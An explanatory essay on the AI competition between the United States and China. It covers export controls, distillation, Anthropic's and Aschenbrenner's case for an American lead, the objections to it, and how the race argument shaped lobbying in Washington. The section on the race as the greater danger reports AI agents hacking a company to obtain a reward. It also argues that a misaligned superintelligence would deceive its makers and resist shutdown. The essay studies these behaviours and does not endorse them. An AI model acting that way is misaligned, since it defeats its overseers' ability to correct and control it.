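# The AI race between the West and China, and whether the West must stay ahead

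## What the AI race is and how it came to be called one

The AI race is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence, put it to use, sell it abroad and write the rules for it. Private companies build most of the systems. Governments fund research, buy the products, control chip exports and describe the competition as a contest between nations. Here "the West" mostly means the United States. European countries and Britain buy AI, regulate it and supply some of the people and machinery used to make it, but very few of their companies train models close to the best American ones.

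### The competitors

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the American developers that come up most in arguments about China. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips the industry uses to train its models, so its share price and its sales to China are often part of the discussion.

*China's AI runs on American chips*, an essay from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, divides Chinese developers into two groups. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) are technology giants with income from other businesses. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are startups. According to the essay, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while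 ChatGPT has more than twice that many a week.

In the United States, the White House sets policy and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports. In China, the State Council, the national cabinet, sets targets years ahead. Its 2017 AI plan was meant to let companies choose which technical route to take, while the government handled planning, policy support and regulation (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

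### Six terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, is an example. 80,000 Hours calls it the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects a Chinese model to match it within months.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. DeepSeek ran short of it in November 2026. On 16 November the company began capping conversation length and daily use for free users, to keep capacity for paying customers. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* attributes the cap to a lack of chips and data centres rather than a fault in the model.

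Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) contains a typical one. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled items to a factory in China that makes logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer technology). If a Chinese company owns the factory, officials refuse the licence by default.

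Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, with or without its owner's permission. A laboratory might give a rival's model a million programming problems, then train its own model to produce similar answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as one part of a wider habit of "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone to reduce wind resistance. Chinese laboratories also adopt efficiency improvements that American ones have already proven, and read what American researchers publish.

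An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the state-run People's Daily Online, describes it as the largest open model in the world. Anyone with enough hardware can now run or alter it, and Moonshot cannot take it back. Most Chinese companies release their best models this way, though less consistently than their reputation suggests. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, yet in November 2026 Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed and promised only smaller versions for download.

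Adoption is the use of AI by firms, public bodies and armed forces, as distinct from building the best model. For example, 260 Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek's models. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites this as evidence of how quickly China moves from invention to everyday use.

### Several contests under one name

Heather West, who leads the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, complained in an interview with GZERO Media that people talk about the AI race as if it were one thing. She said the United States is winning the race to build the most capable model, China is winning the race to get its models used around the world, and Europe is winning the race to regulate. Domestic adoption and military use are also separate races, and the standings differ from one race to the next.

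The contest to build the most capable model is the easiest to score because researchers can give every model the same test problems. American models rank first on most measures, and West estimated that Chinese models were four to eight months behind.

Adoption at home is harder to judge. Klaassen and McDonald, two researchers with Oxford posts, argue that China may be years ahead in it. They point to China's 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and to its stock of industrial robots, which is growing faster than the rest of the world's combined. By contrast, they say, only 40% of American and European firms have integrated AI into their work. But their essay gives no Chinese figure to compare with the 40%, and while the robots and cranes show that Chinese industry installs machinery quickly, much of that machinery owes little to the kind of model that DeepSeek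 or OpenAI builds. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* reports Tencent's claim of more than 10 million daily users for its WorkBuddy assistant, which suggests heavy office use in China too. A Chinese lead looks plausible in factories and ports, but nobody has shown one in offices.

Abroad, Chinese models lead in one ranking of use, but American companies still earn most of the money. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, ranks those models by traffic. In the third week of November 2026, Chinese models held seven of the top ten places and 89% of the traffic in that ranking, OhmyNews reported, with DeepSeek alone above half. The ranking overstates how widely cheap Chinese models are used, because OpenRouter's developers watch prices closely and can switch models easily, and because it doesn't count people who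 open ChatGPT directly.

West gave two reasons why foreign customers choose Chinese models anyway. The models cost less and do most tasks about as well, and customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't have to fear that Washington will cut off the supply. That fear has some basis, because American officials placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a video caption accompanying *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026).

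Both governments have published aims for military AI. China's State Council wanted AI to raise "national defense strength" and asked for a two-way exchange between civilian and military research. The White House's summary page for *America's AI Action Plan* includes among its goals the adoption of AI in the Department of Defense and secure data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. Published aims are a poor guide to which country leads, and armed forces keep their best systems secret, so outsiders have little basis for ranking the two.

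Rule-making can mean passing laws or setting the technical standards that other countries end up using. The European Union leads in legislation. Its AI Act was the first comprehensive AI law and a model that others point to, though West noted that Europe has yet to finish putting it into effect. American officials argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards for the world. They also want to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies where governments negotiate AI rules.

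Some comparisons also confuse inputs with results. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which Klaassen and McDonald consider perhaps the most critical weakness in the Western position. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, disagrees in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She points out that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and that power can't be turned into compute without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. She seems to be right for now, since DeepSeek rationed its free users because it was short of chips and data centres. If Chinese factories learn to make enough good chips, the cheap electricity will matter much more. Alibaba announced in November 2026 that it was already training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, but did not disclose the scale.

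### From the 2017 plan to the dispute over slowing down

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over a trillion yuan. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and sought a first-mover advantage for China. It acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, major original results in theory, and enough first-rate researchers. It also said that China must minimise the risks of AI and keep its development safe and controllable.

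American officials quoted the 2030 goal five years later. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips. The bureau's officials gave largely military reasons, writing that the Chinese state used such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had stated the broader aim, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The bureau's staff tied the new rules to that phrase at a briefing, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The phrase doesn't specify the size of the lead, and when Qian asked people in Washington four years later how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer.

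All this happened before most people had used a capable chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the chip rules.

For two years the commercial boom that followed seemed confined to America. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek, a company few people outside China had heard of, released R1, an open-weight model that reportedly performed about as well as the best-known American ones. DeepSeek said the model cost $6 million to train, while American companies were spending tens of millions. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*). Shares in its supply chain fell too. Fortune (2025) reported falls of over 19% at the chip designer Broadcom and more than 15% in the American-listed shares of TSMC,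 the Taiwanese manufacturer.

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Many people concluded that China had caught up. A share price is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it reflects investors' fears about future competition and chip sales, and Chinese models still trailed by some months nearly two years later. But Qian thinks many in Washington "are still living in the DeepSeek shock", and strong Chinese releases reinforce the shock. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Zimmermann wrote that the company was quickly catching up to Anthropic and OpenAI.

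President Trump's administration officially framed AI as a race on 23 July 2025, when it published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The introduction to *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance" and cites the space race as one that Americans won. The comparison is loose because dominance, unlike a Moon landing, has no agreed finishing line. The plan's goals also cover every contest described above, from the most powerful systems to exports and the Pentagon.

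In the autumn of 2026 the argument turned to whether the leaders should slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The Chinese commerce ministry objected within two days, as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. On the American side, Trump also objected, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and the commentator Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

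Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with proposals for legislation, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has used the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Both men want the United States in front, but Amodei thinks the lead gives companies time to be cautious, while Trump argues that caution would lose it.

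Amodei also called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic's closest competitors are therefore also American, and some of the pressure to hurry would remain even if China dropped out of the race.

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether the West must stay ahead of China and, if so, in which of these contests. The second is how much trying to stay ahead undermines safety, meaning the work of preventing powerful AI systems from causing grave harm through misuse or by escaping human control. A person can think the lead is vital but that pursuing it sacrifices too much safety, or doubt that the lead matters and want the safety work done anyway.

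## The case for keeping democracies ahead, and the objections

People who say that the West must stay ahead of China in AI seldom set out the whole argument in one place. It has five premises:

1. Whoever builds the most capable AI shapes the rules for its use.
2. AI can do the work of police officers, censors and informers, so it makes repression cheaper and frees rulers from depending on people who might refuse orders.
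3. AI shifts military and cyber power towards whoever has the better systems.
4. A lead compounds, because a country with better models and more chips can use them to build the next models faster.
5. A lead gives its holder time for safety work and bargaining power with Beijing.

The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should stay ahead. People can accept it without accepting every premise. Someone who doubts that a lead compounds might still want one for military reasons, and someone who cares only about safety might accept the conclusion without having any opinion on Chinese censorship.

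### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026). Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028, and describes two scenarios for that year.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington has tightened its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away. When an American company makes another advance like Claude Mythos, Chinese companies don't match it until 2029 or 2030. They hardly compete for customers outside a few autocracies. In the scenario Anthropic fears, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba run cheap, adequate models across poorer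 countries.

The feared scenario resembles the present in one respect, since Anthropic estimates that American models now lead by "at least several months." Anthropic's target would therefore require the United States to extend its lead to a year or two, not just maintain it.

Anthropic asks American policymakers to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through smugglers or foreign data centres, and to tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment. It also asks them to punish companies that distil American models through fake accounts, to make clear in law that the practice is illegal, and to promote American chips and models abroad.

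All three measures would also help Anthropic's business, by slowing competitors that undercut its prices and by bringing it foreign customers. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) makes this accusation. It reports that Anthropic charges two to three times as much as OpenAI for the same amount of text, and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own interest in the matter, and its reporters explicitly set aside the merits of the proposals. Anthropic's motive is a good reason to check its claims about its rivals, but doesn't make any of the five premises false.

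### Aschenbrenner and decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic version of the case in June 2024. His chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", from the essay series Situational Awareness, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that the first country to build it could dominate every other. The usual name for a lead that large is a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the writer Dan Wang explains in a letter quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

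Aschenbrenner's example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thought the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If superintelligent researchers made a century of military progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's was in 1991. He thought the leader could then find an enemy's quietest nuclear submarines and shoot down its missiles, so even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the side that was behind.

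By the same arithmetic, a four-month lead is worth a little over three ordinary years, and a three-year gap in equipment doesn't usually cause an army to collapse. Aschenbrenner answers that an "intelligence explosion" could make even months decisive. AI systems would take over the research that improves AI, each generation would speed up the next, and a rival a few months behind might have roughly human-level systems while the leader's were far more capable. So a lead of months would let the leader dominate only if AI improved extremely fast and the leader used it to build and deploy weapons or hacking tools before the rival reached the same level.

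Anthropic makes a weaker claim than this. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, while Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage. That position is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to want a very large lead.

### Whether AI carries its builders' values

Anthropic argues that the political systems where companies build the most advanced AI will shape its rules and norms. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wants the United States to compete harder with China but rejects this claim. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) uses the internet as a counterexample. American engineers designed it to resist central control, but China turned its part into a system of surveillance and censorship, with a good deal of help from American companies, and now sells the tools abroad.

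Drexel thinks a country has to put values into a technology deliberately, and that China is doing this more seriously than the United States. Chinese regulations require AI models to "uphold core socialist values", while American companies mostly write statements of principle. He thinks cheap Chinese models will probably outsell slightly better American ones that do little for democracy anyway. Anthropic partly agrees, since it lists worldwide sales as a separate front in the competition and asks for government help with them. If sales also matter, building the best model first doesn't by itself determine who makes the rules.

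Users can also remove the values a developer put into an open-weight model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that the American company Perplexity trained the censorship out of DeepSeek's R1 and offered the modified version. Anthropic warns that criminals and hostile governments can strip the safeguards out of any open-weight model in the same way.

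Another objection is that a democracy could misuse such a lead at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that governments outside the historically authoritarian countries have expanded surveillance too. Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that he prefers democracy because it can correct its errors, not because he is sure its values are right. But he also writes that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition.

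The premise about repression makes this worse. If AI frees a ruler from depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, it frees an elected president as well as a party secretary. The danger is probably smaller in democracies because they start with courts, elections and a free press. But that depends on whether those institutions can still restrain a government that needs fewer people to carry out its orders, and a lead over China doesn't help them do so.

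A few companies might also end up in control. In the 2028 that Anthropic prefers, a small number of laboratories lead the world, and all of them are American. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described that prospect with horror in a September 2026 blog post, translated in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He fears a future in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources and everyone else has only weak AI, and he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to prevent it. He works for a competitor, but people outside China can share his worry. Anthropic says elected governments should be responsible for AI's rules, so its argument depends on governments being able to control companies like Anthropic.

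### Repression with fewer people

Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that need, and Aschenbrenner imagined robotic police and soldiers so obedient that a ruler need never fear a coup. As evidence of this trend, Anthropic says that state security agencies in Xinjiang, in western China, have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human staff alone could not have managed.

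In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested the connection between AI and repression across China by combining records of unrest with government purchasing contracts. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. After local unrest, officials bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products for both the state and commercial customers.

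This last result is relevant to an old hope that repression would hold back Chinese technology. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how censorship and surveillance can damage an economy's ability to innovate, but also how surveillance produces data that improves AI, which in turn improves surveillance. In facial recognition, at least, the contracts seem to have helped the companies that got them, and Beraja and colleagues detected no harm to other companies.

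The contractors were also more likely to export. Anthropic says such exports have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent, and Drexel describes Chinese "smart city" systems with built-in surveillance spreading through Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ding doubts that these exports spread authoritarianism. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see no reason to expect Chinese internet infrastructure to increase repression by governments that haven't already embraced it. Their point is fair for democracies that buy Chinese equipment. It is less reassuring for people whose governments already embrace repression, because those governments would presumably find cheaper surveillance useful.

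This evidence concerns cameras and older recognition software. Language models would add the ability to read text. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that sifting surveillance data once took millions of human analysts, and that a language model can learn from a few examples to pick out a particular kind of text, such as criticism of the government. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that censors' existing software mostly looks for banned words, so people evade it easily. Someone who replaces a leader's name with a pun will get past a list of words, but perhaps not past a model that can recognize the pun. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) says it is unclear how much governments already use language models this way.

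*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually weaken dictatorships. It reasons that autonomous AI systems feel no loyalty and fear no punishment, so a regime can't discipline them as it does officials, and that automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The point about loyalty depends on engineers failing to make AI obedient, in which case democracies will have disobedient AI as well. If engineers succeed, Aschenbrenner's perfectly reliable police become possible.

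The premise is well supported for facial recognition and plausible for language models, but it doesn't establish that an American lead would help. China built its surveillance system while its best models were behind America's, and reading private messages for signs of dissent doesn't require the best model. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, the United States could delay some of the newest tools by that long, but it could not take away the tools Chinese police already have.

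### Military and cyber power

Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Ding thinks Anthropic is badly wrong about how armies change. He studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses and found that each took decades to spread. Electricity transformed armed forces slowly, and mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputes Anthropic's suggestion that China would put equally good AI to use faster than America, noting that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

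Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, makes a related complaint about the phrase "lead in AI". In *The Race to What?* (2026), he argues that a higher benchmark score doesn't threaten anyone on its own, because people still have to find the minerals, build the drones and train the units that fly them. He would ask whether an advantage works outside a test, whether the other side has a countermeasure, and whether the advantage will last beyond the next model release.

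These objections are weaker for cyber weapons, which need no factory and can run on existing computers. Anthropic's best example is its own model Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Ding partly agrees, because Chinese rules might require a company to report vulnerabilities to the government first, though he finds the rules ambiguous. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox fixes show that it can help defenders.

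A country with a few months of exclusive access to a model like Mythos might therefore be able to do real damage, or to repair its own systems before an enemy attacks them. That is a reason to want to be first with particular capabilities, but neither country would become dominant this way unless its advantage lasted.

### Whether a follower would catch up

Anthropic thinks a lead lasts because chips allow experiments, experiments produce better methods, and AI models increasingly help run the experiments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the strong form of this belief, that once AI does all AI research, progress depends only on how good one's best system is. The leader then improves faster than anyone else, and even a small gap grows until nobody can close it.

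Automated research could make each month of a lead more valuable without making the lead longer. Suppose that capability doubles every four months, and that a Chinese company follows exactly the same path as an American one, four months later. The American model is then always twice as capable. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, then once both companies have reached that stage, a four-month lead is worth four doublings, and the American model is sixteen times as capable. The Chinese company is still four months behind. To lengthen the lead, the leader needs something the follower can't get, such as more chips.

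Followers also have advantages that the calculation leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three people who later wrote about the triple risk, points out that adding computing power and data brings smaller and smaller improvements. This makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it, especially if a follower can distil a competitor's model. A government that steals the model's parameters may not need to catch up at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that the cost of running AI models fell 280-fold in two years, from $20 to $0.07 for a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). A poorer company may therefore soon be able to afford what only the richest can afford this year.

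Wang, writing in late 2025, was sceptical of decisive strategic advantage for the same reason. Chinese laboratories were close behind, and unless the advantage were immediately decisive, he saw no reason why the United States would keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it had lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Drexel notes that the bomb monopoly lasted four years. That is twice the longest lead Anthropic hopes for, and the Soviet Union still built a bomb.

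Anthropic replies that Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and that governments can act against all three. Aschenbrenner similarly wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets before China stole them. Both they and their critics think the lead would gradually disappear if nothing changed, but they disagree about how much of that loss anyone can prevent. Better enforcement could plausibly reduce smuggling, but it would be much harder to stop Chinese researchers from reading published work or having the same ideas.

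### Time for safety, and how Beijing might react

Aschenbrenner thought a lead mattered most for safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could pause at a dangerous stage, perhaps for six months, to make sure it could control its systems, but with a lead of only two months it would rush. Anthropic similarly argues that companies and governments in a close race skip precautions because they fear falling behind. In a later essay on pacing, Amodei assumes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

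Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and thinks the question needs more research. One difficulty is that American companies also compete with each other. Even if China were two years behind, Anthropic could not spend two years on safety without losing its customers to OpenAI, unless the government made both of them wait. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's argument relied on the government wanting to use its lead to make AI safer, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

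The other benefit of a lead is bargaining power. Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty between equals because either side could secretly break it and win. He proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted American safety rules. Anthropic makes the milder claim that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. Ding replies that the tighter chip controls needed to gain that lead would damage cooperation.

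A Chinese government that believed it was about to lose might also turn to force or sabotage instead of negotiating. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window", and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on how China might respond. If Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American programme while it still had the chance. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

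Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why China might not attack. Its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not do enough damage, and bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is a desperate act. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Aschenbrenner wanted to make his offer under those same conditions. For the offer to work, China's leaders would have to believe that they had lost and that attacking would be worse than accepting.

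### The race as the greater danger

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should not race to superintelligence. They see three risks, hence the "triple risk" of the title. One is that the United States might lose. Nothing guarantees that the country that starts a race will win it, and China may not be racing yet. They note that China is not working with the secrecy of a nuclear weapons programme and has not publicly stated that it aims to reach superintelligence first. An American race could give it a reason to try to get there first.

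War is another risk, and it could start even if neither side deliberately tried to stop its rival. Each side would hand more military decisions to machines, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Governments can count missiles but can't easily count AI capability, so two countries might both go to war expecting to win. The authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who believes that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. They answer that fear of a first strike can make governments quick to shoot whether or not it is justified.

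They think the worst risk is that nobody would control the winning system. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they want, but they can't see why a system behaves that way, and it may behave differently once it is in use. The authors cite the investigations of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. Even without hating anybody, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have a reason to deceive its makers and stop them from switching it off, since it could achieve little once it was off.

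Critics of racing argue that it makes losing control of AI more likely, because building a powerful system is quicker than building a safe one. A race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever is least careful. The critics quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to lose to a rival. Some people sincerely held a similar view during the Cold War, expressed in the slogan "better dead than Red".

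How persuasive this argument is depends largely on how likely one thinks loss of control is. The authors admit that the probability is uncertain. In the 2023 survey they use, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of AI that seeks power appearing by 2043. This shows that the worry is common among experts, but it doesn't measure the danger. The authors argue that if a mistake could end in human extinction, even a modest probability of it would outweigh a large geopolitical advantage.

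Their claim that China isn't racing is less secure. It may be true of the government, but Liu, at DeepSeek, wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same things anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". Chinese companies could reach superintelligence through ordinary competition, without an order from Beijing. The United States would then face much the same problem as if China had been racing.

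The authors don't have a complete alternative either. They doubt that countries could verify a ban on superintelligence, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible on ordinary hardware. They would start modestly, by bringing Chinese experts into international discussions on safety, doing more research, and giving the results away. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch was in nobody's interest. A country could share methods for controlling AI in the same way, whether it is ahead or behind.

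This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's argument, because both depend on the same technology. If AI becomes powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear state within months, it is also powerful enough to frighten China into attacking and to escape the control of the people who built it. Bauschard notices the same problem in Amodei's writing, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. If AI turns out to be less powerful, both the triple risk and the value of building it first shrink.

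### Three claims in one

People who say the West must stay ahead may mean that China should not dominate, that the West should lead, or that the West should lead by as much as possible. These claims need different amounts of support.

The claim that China should not dominate is the easiest to defend. It follows from the evidence on surveillance and the military uses of AI. Even Bauschard, who criticises Amodei, accepts it. He wants democracies to have enough technological, economic and military strength to deter an attack. They could have that strength with a small lead or none, if they had good defences and could make what they needed.

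The case for a Western lead depends on showing that leading brings a benefit that parity does not. The best candidate is early access to dangerous capabilities, such as those of Mythos, which gives defenders time to repair their systems. A lead of a few months is enough for that, and the United States already has a lead of that size. The argument that the leading country spreads democratic values adds little unless its government also decides what those values require of AI and manages to sell the result.

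Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months, Aschenbrenner's of two years and Jake Sullivan's 2022 statement all rest on the claim that the West should lead by as much as possible. That claim assumes that controls on chips and distillation can hold back a determined follower, that Washington would use the extra time for safety, and that China would accept its position peacefully. The first assumption can at least be measured. The other two are predictions about how governments would behave in a situation none of them has faced, and if China would not accept its position peacefully, a larger lead is more dangerous than a smaller one.

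## How the race argument shapes policy in Washington and Beijing

Nobody can yet check how Washington would use a two-year lead, but speeches, lobbying filings, laws and government plans show what American and Chinese leaders have already said and done in the name of the race. These documents are weaker evidence of motive, since a company that wants a contract may send Washington the same letter as one that fears the Chinese Communist Party.

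### Who brought the China argument to Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is both a detailed history of the lobbying and an argument. Its author co-wrote an academic paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the think tanks in the story. Many of the underlying documents are public, though, and Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes several at length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

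Transformer dates the American fear of losing to China to the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Within a year, American executives were appealing to that fear in Congress, and the list of things they want has grown since.

| Who cited China | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2018 | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, and no break-up of the company |
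| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military | Around 2019 to 2024 | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release |
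| OpenAI | March 2025 | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data, and relief from state laws |
| Google | March 2025 | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Fewer barriers to building power supplies and deploying AI, and government capacity to test powerful models |
| Nvidia | Since 2025 | Freedom to sell its chips abroad |

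Some of these requests contradict each other. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America wins, while Nvidia wants to sell them abroad and says that is how America wins. People can therefore use the race argument to make whatever policy they already favour sound urgent. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

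Several of the speakers profited. While warning about China, Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and refers to it in every proposal, including the one on copyright. In 2017, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things a person can.) One of the officials later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

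Under President Biden, the argument also came from researchers and officials who were motivated by fear of AGI itself rather than by profit. Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, worked on the national security commission and then in the White House. WIRED traced the 2022 chip controls partly to him and two colleagues. People in this circle thought that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to get it would dominate. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China".

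### One argument under two presidents

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Among other things, the order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, defended the repeal by pointing to DeepSeek's R1 and complained that Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

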